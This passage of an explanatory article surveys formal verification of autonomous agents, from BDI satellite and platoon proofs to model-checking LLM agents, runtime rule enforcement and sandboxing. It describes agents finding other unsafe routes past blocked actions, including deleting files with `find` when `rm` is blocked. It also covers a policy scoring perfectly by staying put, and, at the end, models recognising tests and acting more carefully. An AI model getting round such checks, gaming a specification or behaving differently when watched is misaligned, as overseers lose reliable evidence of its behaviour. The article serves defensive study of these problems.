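| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Unsafe |
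| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At 22.5 ft/s, checking only the middle acceleration would have passed an unsafe system. Even at 19.5 ft/s, the full claim remains unproved. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together now may not be the most dangerous one overall, because it can change the next advisory. The pilot has three choices at each of ten steps, which gives a finite set of at most 59,049 sequences of accelerations. A tool could check them all, but the tools used here did not.

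### Controllers that see through a camera

Camera images are difficult to verify because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Most image benchmarks therefore start from one photograph and check whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original photograph.

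Changes in camera position are closer to what a robot encounters, but the ranges tested are tiny. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 questions, but a moving robot would leave the verified range almost immediately.

Engineers can cover a wider range of situations by adding a second network that generates the images. In one benchmark, this network draws a road scene from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the scenery. A verification tool can then check every combination of these five values within a region, instead of handling thousands of separate pixels. The tool α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions, some of them about networks with tens of millions of parameters. The same approach lets tools check a controller that uses a camera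 to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. In that case, the generator needs only the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for the surroundings. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so the controller could still fail on other real camera images.

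## What does a proof about a finite model say about the real environment?

A proof about a finite model holds in the real environment only if the model's assumptions hold there, and the proof can't show that they do. Engineers can keep the assumptions few, write them down and check some of them while the agent is running. These measures help a lot with a satellite or a line of trucks, but much less with an agent whose actions matter mainly through their effects on people.

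### Checking what the agent believes

Many robots have two layers of software. A control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and thrust, and a decision-making program chooses what to do next. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) verifies only the second layer. The program is a rational agent, meaning that it stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so a checker can look up what the agent believed when it acted. In the paper's satellite example, an "abstraction engine" between the two layers turns measurements into statements. A drop in fuel pressure, for example, becomes "thruster x is broken".

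Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual code rather than a model derived from it, and leaves out the physics entirely. Whenever the agent acts, AJPF supplies new percepts and explores every possible combination of them. The claim to be proved changes too, from $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, "at every moment, nothing bad is happening", to $\Box B_{agent}\neg\text{bad}$, "at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening".

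With $k$ yes-or-no percepts, there are $2^k$ combinations at each step. Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control agent has four:

- The car is a safe distance behind the one in front.
- The car is at the speed limit.
- The driver is pressing the accelerator.
- The driver is pressing the brake.

That makes 16 combinations. The claim is that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. For a single decision, the agent's rules let it accelerate in three of the 16. In two, the driver is pressing only the accelerator, and in the third the driver is pressing neither pedal and the car is below the speed limit. The distance is safe in all three, so the claim holds.

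There are $16^{10}$ possible sequences of percepts over ten steps, or about 1.1 trillion. A search over states avoids listing every sequence, but each added percept still doubles the number of percept combinations. A version of the agent that can change lanes has seven percepts, and so 128 combinations.

In four of the 16 combinations, the driver is accelerating and braking at once. Dennis and colleagues kept these, noting that a faulty sensor could report both. As in the cell method for continuous environments, the extra cases may cause false alarms but don't weaken a proof.

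The proof still depends on two assumptions about the percepts. The first is that the list of percepts is complete, and Dennis and colleagues compiled it by hand from the abstraction engine's code. The second, which they made in the satellite study, is that percepts change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. If a thruster breaks while the real agent is deciding what to do, the proof may not apply.

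### Satellites and trucks

The satellites have to take up positions in a formation and cope with broken fuel lines. Dennis and colleagues reported these results, among others:

| Claim | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | No thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs also succeed | One thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
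| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If all four followers respond, the leader always goes from believing they are in a square to believing they are in a line | Messages from the followers | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

"Every combination of percepts" therefore means every combination of the percepts they chose to include. They could not extend the second claim to all three thrusters because the checker would have taken too long. Running real code is also slow, whereas Storm took a fraction of a second to analyse a version of Orchard with more states than any model in this table.

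The check was still useful because AJPF found cases that the team's earlier tests, in simulation and on hardware, had missed. In one, the satellite aborts a manoeuvre and then learns that another thruster has broken. In another, a thruster it has repaired breaks again. The team added plans for both.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied the method to platoons, in which vehicles automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking the agent code took about 12 hours. AJPF can't handle clocks, and checking several vehicles together would have taken too long, so they built a second model from timed automata. Checking this model with a leader and three other vehicles took less than three seconds. It showed, among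 other things, that joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre takes as long as the engineers expect. Neither check covers the software that steers the vehicles and controls their speed.

### Jilk's objection: good intentions are not outcomes

Jilk objects that proofs of this kind cover an agent's intentions, not its actions or their outcomes. He imagines a robot with a small component that can output only "good" or "bad" to announce what kind of action the robot will choose. A developer can easily prove that the component always outputs "good", but the proof establishes nothing about the robot's actions, because the rest of the software determines them.

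He thinks layered designs have a milder form of the same problem, because they leave out how the robot interprets its sensors and carries out its decisions, which is the hard part. Even a simple rule such as "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing. A list of weapons and poisons will never be complete, and a ban on causing death requires a definition of "cause".

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and Alves (2017) used AJPF to check that, when a crash is unavoidable, a car's agent picks the less damaging obstacle if it can. The proof can't show that the car has correctly judged which obstacle is less damaging. Fernandes and colleagues represented the environment as a simple matrix, and they say that their aim was to verify the agent's plans rather than evaluate real-world applications.

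Dennis and colleagues agree that their guarantees concern decisions and not external effects. Their answer is that engineers can state the missing links to the world as separate assumptions. In one of their examples, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

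- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
- The person stays still.

Together with the AJPF result, these assumptions imply that the robot will actually find the person, which is a claim about the world. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. Dennis and colleagues argue that users might never notice such an assumption in the code of a single large model of the robot and its surroundings.

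Jilk is right about what the model checker proves, but his imaginary component makes these proofs look less informative than they are. The faults in the satellite software were real errors in the program that makes the decisions, and the engineers fixed them. His objection is much stronger when perception is the main source of danger. "The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square" is easy to write down, but nobody can prove it for a camera in a collapsed building, and it will sometimes be false. The robot could then leave while somebody is still buried there, without violating any property that AJPF proved.

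A mistake in another component can be just as dangerous. The cruise-control agent relies on a formula for the safe distance, which Dennis and colleagues took from an earlier study that had proved it prevents collisions. Suppose a programmer implementing the formula left out the distance the car travels before it reacts. At 30 m/s with a one-second delay, the car would follow 30 metres too closely, but the proof that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe would still hold.

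The two sides hardly disagree about narrow systems. Jilk accepts that limited proofs can be useful for autonomous systems in "a narrow and regulated domain". He argues against the idea that such proofs could guarantee good outcomes from a general AI that has to work in any environment.

### Combining proofs about separate parts

The rescue example uses assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that each component does its job if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and then look for other components or measurements that justify those assumptions. Dennis and colleagues added a second robot that lifts rubble, and combined three statements:

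1. If the searching robot believes it has found a person, it sends a message to the lifting robot.
2. If the lifting robot receives the message, it eventually believes the person is free.
3. Every message arrives.

They checked the first two statements separately, one for each robot, and assumed the third. Together, the three statements imply that whenever the searching robot believes it has found a person, the lifting robot will eventually believe that the person is free. If the robots have $m$ and $n$ states, the separate checks cover $m + n$ states, while a joint check might have to cover $m \times n$.

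The assumptions must not be circular. Suppose two robots meet in a doorway, and each is proved to move once the other has moved. Both proofs are correct, but the robots may wait forever.

Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that lets them combine their two checks. To check the agent code, they removed all time limits from the model of its surroundings, so that "the message arrives within three seconds" became "the message eventually arrives". The untimed model allows every behaviour that the timed model allows, and more, so whatever they prove about the agent's decisions also holds with the time limits. To check the timing, they replaced the agent code with a simple automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. If both checks succeed, the claims about decisions and timing hold for the whole platoon.

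The theorem depends on the automaton matching the code, but Kamali and colleagues wrote the automaton by hand. They then used AJPF to test the code against formulas that describe the automaton's behaviour. This is good evidence of a match, but they hope to generate the automaton automatically from the code instead.

Separate proofs can also save work when the system changes. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reused an existing platooning agent with minor changes and did not have to re-verify its earlier properties.

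### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. In Kamali and colleagues' timed model, the leader gives a joining vehicle a limited time to change lanes and close up. If no confirmation arrives in time, the leader tells the vehicle that made room to close the gap again. The leader's timer works as a simple monitor of the assumption that vehicles complete their manoeuvres on time.

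A monitor also needs a safe response for when an assumption fails. Kamali and colleagues considered one procedure to keep the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and another to dissolve it if the delay continued. Adding these to the agent created too many states for AJPF to verify any property, so they left the procedures out. The verified agent therefore has no plan for a communication failure, which is when the proof stops applying.

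A monitor may also detect a failure too late. The braking car from the earlier example can stop from 20 m/s within 25 metres. On ice, it might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres. A monitor that compares expected and actual deceleration would detect the problem as soon as the car braked, but if the obstacle was 50 metres away, the car would still hit it. To prevent the collision, the monitor would need an earlier sign of ice, such as a temperature reading or a brief test of the brakes.

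Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, proposed running a model checker while the agent operates. They designed a simplified language for agents that control autonomous vehicles. If engineers know the probability of each percept and of each action's success, an agent written in this language can be modelled as a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker can then predict the results of the agent's possible plans before the agent chooses one.

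This approach works even if the sensors are sometimes wrong, as long as the probabilities are correct. Izzo and colleagues' first theorem assumes that percepts and the results of actions are independent. Fog could violate this assumption by affecting several sensors at once. Their second theorem allows dependence if engineers can also model the environment and the human operators as Markov chains. Modelling the operators in particular may be as hard as the original problem.

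### When the agent learns after the proof

A proof about an agent's code may stop applying when the agent learns. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out which changes are safe without a new check. In her framework, a plan is a finite automaton, and each transition has a condition that specifies which actions trigger it. The answer depends on the kind of claim:

| Change to the plan | "X never happens" | "Whenever X happens, Y eventually follows" |
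|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move an action to another existing transition from the same state, or make the agent stay in that state | Still holds | Needs a new check |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

Deleting or narrowing a transition can only remove runs, so whatever was true of every run remains true. Gordon's example is a planetary lander that receives samples from a rover, which must never deliver them while the lander is transmitting. If the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody has to check that rule again.

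Moving an action doesn't let the agent do anything new, so it can't break a "never" claim. But it may create a loop. For example, a rover's plan may say that taking a sample sends it to a state where it must deliver the sample. If the rover changes the plan to stay in the sampling state instead, it may collect samples forever and never deliver any.

The table has two exceptions. A deletion may leave a plan with no runs. Such a plan satisfies every claim but is useless. If several agents keep separate plans, only the changes in the first row remain safe, because moving an action in one plan may create a new transition in the combined plan.

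When a new check is necessary, it can be much faster than the first one. Gordon tested this on three agents with 45 states each. After an agent widened a condition, a full check of a "whenever" claim took 2,871 seconds on average. Her fastest method examined only the affected transition and took 0.000006 seconds, almost half a billion times faster. It never passes a change that breaks the claim, but half of its results on these plans were false alarms. An agent could try another change after each alarm.

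These results are hard to apply to neural networks. A training step usually changes many of a network's weights and may alter its choices in many states, so it rarely amounts to deleting a transition. Engineers can verify the retrained network from scratch, or use a governor or shield whose proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

### The dispute over world models

The largest proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI, because conditions change and a deceptive system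 might recognise that it is being tested.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from level 0, meaning no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. A system can mix levels, for example by using a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of society.

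The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world, as Jilk argued in 2016. Physics and chemistry are incomplete, chaotic systems are predictable only for a limited time, and models of psychology and society are far less successful. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

Their first reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

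$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This is correct, but it requires a very small $\varepsilon$. Suppose an agent acts ten times a second and the model is wrong once in a million steps. The guarantee falls below 50% after about 19 hours. For a 99% guarantee over a year, the model may be wrong only about once in 31 billion steps. To show this by observation with 95% confidence, one machine would have to run for about 300 years without an error. A large fleet could do it faster, but the result would apply only to conditions similar to those observed. An agent that is good at finding unusual plans may also reach the situations where the model is wrong.

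The second reply is that a dangerous AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This shows that good prediction is achievable, but not that people could read or check the model behind it. A safety proof also has to cover every way that harm could happen, while an AI that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

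Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and accurate. They suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists what people might do without predicting what they will do. This works for a car avoiding pedestrians, because physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move. It works less well for an adviser, because if the model allows people to use advice in any way they like, almost any useful answer could lead to harm and the verifier would have to reject it.

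Dalrymple and colleagues' third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, as the assumption that the person is stationary shows in the rescue robot example, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to be true. They also expect progress in automated theorem proving to make verification easier. Better provers would help with the verifier, but they can't show that the world model is correct.

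*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) later added another theoretical limit, arguing that for any finite verifier, some acceptable cases are too complex to be proved acceptable, however much computing power is available. This limit matters less if the verifier is allowed to reject what it can't prove, as the eBPF verifier is. It also doesn't affect whether the world model is accurate.

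*Containment Verification* (2026) avoids most of the dispute by leaving the outside world out of the proof. It verifies a software boundary through which all the AI's actions must pass, and shows that only permitted actions get through. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, but it assumes that there is no way around the boundary. It doesn't cover the timing or hardware of the running system. It also can't show that what the AI tells people is true, because that depends on what the words mean, not on which action delivers them.

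## Can agents built on language models be checked exhaustively?

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb showed in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) that a checker can exhaustively verify an agent built on a language model if the agent works in a small simulated world, has no memory, picks from a short list of actions and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Ordinary agents usually meet none of these conditions. For those agents, engineers can still prove properties of the tools and workflow around the model, but they mostly have to judge the model itself by sampling its behaviour.

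### Strings, files and users

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent program runs the model in a loop. The model writes a reply, and the program carries out any tool call in it, such as a web search or a payment, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole interaction so far as the state and a string of tokens as the action.

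An agent built on a language model is discrete in the textbook sense, because there are finitely many tokens and the program can cap the length of a reply. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ strings of 50 tokens, which is only two or three sentences of text. By comparison, the large vacuum cleaner's room had at most about $5 \times 10^{70}$ states.

If an agent is known and always gives the same reply to the same text, whether it can be checked exhaustively depends only on the number of possible inputs. A web page of 1,000 tokens could be any of $10^{5000}$ strings, and the agent may respond differently to each.

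The environment is also inaccessible. The agent sees only the files it opens and the pages it fetches, and it knows its users only through what they type. It also can't predict the results of its actions, since the same search may return different pages tomorrow and a user may give any answer to a question. Russell and Norvig classified the English tutor's environment the same way in 1995, as discrete but neither accessible nor deterministic.

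### Why identical prompts can give different replies

The model itself adds more uncertainty. At each step it calculates a probability for every token, and the program usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token.

If the program picks tokens at random without cutting off unlikely ones, every token has a nonzero probability, so the agent could in principle write any string. Almost every claim that it never writes a certain command is then false, and a checker can only assess how probable the command is.

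Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the picks repeatable, but it does not remove numerical differences, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes from this randomness. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

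Such differences are tiny in practice, but they can change a reply when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different tokens, everything the model writes afterwards can differ.

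Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many prompts were processed at once. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both differences vanished on this test, though small ones remained on others.

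Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation because the operations a model uses to produce text normally give identical results when the same computation runs twice. On this account, the main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch affects how the processor splits up its sums and therefore how it rounds them.

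The server is then deterministic for someone who knows every request in the batch but nondeterministic for each user, much as poker is deterministic for an agent that knows the order of the deck. Someone checking an agent through a commercial service can't see the other requests, so they can't be sure that a prompt will get the same reply after the check as it did during it.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model by making the calculations independent of batch size. The first implementation reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Rounding also matters above temperature zero because it shifts the token probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. A checker that calculated a failure probability from these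 token probabilities would need to allow for the shift, for example by using intervals.

### Model-checking a language model

Gross and colleagues kept the replies constant by fixing the seeds and running small models on their own computer. Their tool takes a Markov decision process that describes the environment, and builds only the part that the language model can reach:

1. Write the current state as a prompt that also explains the task.
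2. Run the language model on the prompt and translate its reply into one action from a fixed menu. If the reply contains no valid action, use a default or report an error.
3. Add every state to which this action can lead, with its probability.
4. Repeat for each new state until there are none left.
5. Give the resulting Markov chain to Storm, which calculates the probability of reaching a bad state.

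If $I$ turns a state into a prompt, $f$ is the language model and $O$ turns its reply into an action, the policy is

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))).$$

The result therefore applies to the model, the prompt and the translation together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs a new check.

They used three tasks. In Taxi, the agent has to reach a petrol station before it runs out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Stock Market, it buys, sells or holds shares and must not lose all its money and stocks. Gross and colleagues tested five language models and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each entry below gives the probability of failure, followed by the number of states reached and the total time:

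| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 4 h 15 min) | No answer within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 11 min) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 2 min) |
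| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

These results are exact for the policies as they ran on that computer, with no sampling error. They are weak evidence of how well language models can do such tasks, because all five models were very small and Gross and colleagues, who were testing the method, did not try to find good prompts.

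Mistral got a perfect score on Frozen Lake but reached only four squares. Under the rules of the game, this is possible only if it answers "up" in every square of the top row, where it starts. There is nothing above that row, so the agent either stays where it is or slips sideways along it, without ever falling into the water or reaching the goal. The checker's result is correct, but the specification covers only falling in, so an agent can get a perfect score without leaving the top row.

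Running the language models took almost all the time. Llama took about one second per state in Stock Market, and DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged about 15 minutes per state in Frozen Lake. Storm by itself analysed the full Orchard game in a fraction of a second, but with a language model taking one second per state, the same game could take more than six hours.

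### The conditions that ordinary agents break

The study depended on conditions that rarely hold outside a simulation:

| Condition | In the study | In a typical coding or web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | The tool knows the complete state and writes the prompt from it | Nobody can list the state of the web or of a user's mind |
| No memory | Each prompt describes only the current state | The model reads the conversation and earlier tool results |
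| Action menu | Three to six actions | Free text, commands and program code |
| Fixed output | Fixed seeds on one computer | Random picks, and servers with changing loads |

Gross and colleagues list the lack of memory and the deterministic replies among the limits of their method. They expect that access to the model's token probabilities would let them check agents that choose at random. With four actions to choose from, each state would then have up to four branches, which a probabilistic model checker can handle.

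An agent with memory is harder to check exhaustively. Suppose an agent remembers everything, always gives the same reply to the same text, and uses a tool that returns one of ten results. After 20 tool calls there are $10^{20}$ possible histories, and the agent may act differently after each. At one second per history, checking them would take about 3 trillion years. A checker can't merge two histories just because they lead to the same files and the same bank balance, since the text the model reads is still different.

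A language model with a maximum input length has finite memory, so in principle it can be checked exhaustively. The obstacle is the number of texts it might read.

### A payment tool and a shell

Engineers can avoid analysing the language model if they restrict what it can do. Suppose an office agent can act only through a payment tool with two typed arguments, a supplier from a list of 20 and a whole number of pounds from 1 to 500. That gives $20 \times 500 = 10{,}000$ possible calls. The tool also has a monthly budget of £1,000 and rejects any payment larger than the amount left.

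To show that no agent can spend more than £1,000 in a month, a checker needs to test 10,000 calls at each of 1,001 possible balances, or about 10 million steps. Ignoring the choice of supplier, which doesn't affect the balance, reduces the work to 500,500 steps. The result covers every possible agent, including one that picks its words at random, remembers everything or follows an attacker's instructions.

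However, an agent given a forged invoice can still pay £500 to a supplier who is owed nothing. The list and the budget limit the loss, but the tool has no record of which payments are due. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the agent supply an invoice number from a verified list instead of an amount, if they have such a list.

If each payment also carries a message of 50 tokens, the number of possible calls rises from $10^4$ to $10^{254}$. The budget proof still holds, because the message doesn't affect the balance and the checker can ignore it. But a new claim, such as "the agent never reveals one customer's address to another", depends entirely on the message. To check it, someone would have to define which of the $10^{250}$ strings reveal an address, including those that describe it indirectly.

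A shell, which lets the agent type commands to the operating system, is a single tool with a single argument, but that argument can be any command. If an engineer blocks the usual delete command, `rm`, to stop the agent from deleting files, the agent can still delete them with an option of the search command `find` or with a Python program it writes.

The effect of a short command like `python tidy.py` depends on a file that the agent may have written ten steps earlier. To judge the command, a checker has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. As with Pérez-Acle's safe-opening programs, this problem is undecidable without a limit on the program's resources, and with a time limit the prediction can take as long as running the program.

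The engineer can restrict the effects of the commands instead. If the shell runs in a sandbox with no network connection and write access to only one folder, the agent can't change files elsewhere, whatever it types. This holds only if the sandbox has no flaws. The sandbox also doesn't restrict what the agent does to files inside the folder, where a coding agent does all its work.

The guarantee for one tool also depends on the agent's other tools. If an agent has both the payment tool and a shell that can connect to the bank, it may be able to pay without the payment tool, so the budget proof no longer guarantees a limit on its spending.

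### What engineers check instead

When they can't check the whole agent, engineers choose a smaller object:

| Method | What it examines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a workflow graph | The fixed program around the model | All runs of the graph |
| Checking a plan | A list of actions, before the agent carries it out | One run, if each action has one result |
| Temporal-logic check of a trace | The record of a finished run | One run |
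| Rules before each tool call | The proposed call and the run so far | Every run that passes through the rules, but only for faults visible at that moment |
| Markov chain learned from traces | A model estimated from recorded runs | All runs of the estimated chain, but only a sample of the agent's |

Many companies write a workflow graph, in which the model carries out each step and ordinary code determines which step may follow. Suppose an invoice agent reads an invoice, checks the supplier, asks a manager for approval and then pays. If the payment fails, the agent corrects the details and tries again. A checker that follows every transition in the graph soon finds a run in which the second payment uses details that the manager never approved. The company can fix this by sending corrected details back to the manager for approval.

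The graph has five steps, and at each one the checker needs to record only whether the manager has approved the current details, so there are at most ten states. Once the engineers have fixed the arrow, no reply from the model can lead to an unapproved payment if the code enforces the graph. But the model may still misread the amount on the invoice, and a busy manager may approve the wrong amount.

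If the agent makes its own plan, a checker can examine the plan before the agent acts. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models translate plans written in English into input for the model checker NuSMV, which then determined whether each plan would reach its goal. For comparison, they also asked the models directly whether the plans were valid:

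| Model | Method | No usable answer | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o | Direct question | 0% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5 | Direct question | 0% | 99.59% |

If we count unusable translations as failures, GPT-5 was right about 89% of the plans with the model checker, ten percentage points fewer than without it. The model checker, NuSMV, checks only the translation it receives, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. But an engineer can inspect a formal translation, reuse it and find the faulty line.

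Translating English into a formal language is a wider problem. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a standard planning language had the right meaning. They consider specification the main bottleneck.

Engineers can avoid translating the agent's words by checking its tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in a temporal logic and apply them to a trace, the record of the calls an agent made and the results it received. For example,

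$$\mathbf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

requires the agent to follow every search, sooner or later, with a citation. A finished trace is finite, so the checker can give an exact answer for that run. It says nothing about the next one.

Testing only an agent's final answers can miss faults in how it reached them. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure with up to 50 required tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the correct answer was always known. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-397B answered questions about program code. About half of its answers were correct, but with an ordinary prompt none of the correct ones was fully supported by what it had looked up.

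Some tools called verifiers give a much weaker kind of result. Kwok and colleagues built one that uses a language model to score whole runs. It scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task about 78% of the time. This is useful for picking the best of several attempts, but it doesn't prove anything about any of them.

### Rules enforced before each call

A checker can also apply rules while the agent is running and block a call before it takes effect. This is the governor described earlier, with a language model as the agent. Elkoussy and Perez say that one such system, AgentSpec, applies its rules step by step, and that existing systems of this kind do little reasoning about the order of steps. If a rule forbids payments above £100, a checker that looks at each payment separately will allow ten payments of £100. To prevent this, the checker has to keep a running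 total.

Even with a record of the whole run, the checker can't enforce every rule. It can block a payment that comes before approval, because the violation is visible at once. But if a rule requires the agent to cite a source, the checker can't detect a violation until the run ends, because the agent may still cite one. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run is over.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of enforcing their rules. In the first, the program blocked a call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. In the second, the program ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. They scored each run by the weighted share of the rules it satisfied. Averaged over the seven models, the score was 0.76 with no enforcement, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 when the program could end the run.

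The lower score for stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily mean the agents did more harm, because a run that ends early misses its remaining steps, and these count as violations. Whether stopping is safe depends on the task. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway through a series of transactions can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

Dantas and colleagues report that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents. In another study, on a customer-service benchmark, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left agents completing fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The second finding comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so these percentages may change a lot with further research.

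The two results are compatible. A rule can reliably stop the actions it describes without making the task safe, because an agent with many tools usually has several ways to cause the same harm. Guaranteeing that the task is safe requires rules that cover all of those ways, as the payment tool's budget does for spending.

### Markov chains learned from recorded runs

A monitor that only detects violations may act too late, so ProbGuard and similar tools try to predict them. They group the situations in recorded runs into a small number of states, count how often each state follows another, and use the counts to estimate a Markov chain. During a new run, a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely the current state is to lead to a bad one, and the tool can intervene if the risk is too high.

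Suppose a household robot has left the stove on in an empty kitchen 1,000 times in its recorded runs, and a fire started in 20 of those cases. The estimated risk in that state is 2%, and the robot can turn the stove off before anything burns. A fixed rule could also turn the stove off, but only if an engineer had thought to write it.

The calculation covers every run of the chain, but the chain is estimated from a sample. If the robot passed through a state 300 times and nothing went wrong, the chain gives that state a risk of zero. The true risk could still be about 1%, by the sampling rule for failures that never occurred. At that risk, a robot that passes through the state 20 times a day would have an 18% chance of an accident each day.

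A Markov chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, whereas a language model's output can depend on the whole conversation. The robot may behave differently in the empty kitchen if someone said an hour ago that they would be back in a minute. The engineers can add such facts to the states, but each addition leaves fewer recorded examples per state.

### When a model can recognise a test

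Every estimate from sample runs assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use. If it behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, running more tests won't reveal the difference.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it looked for signs inside the model that this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

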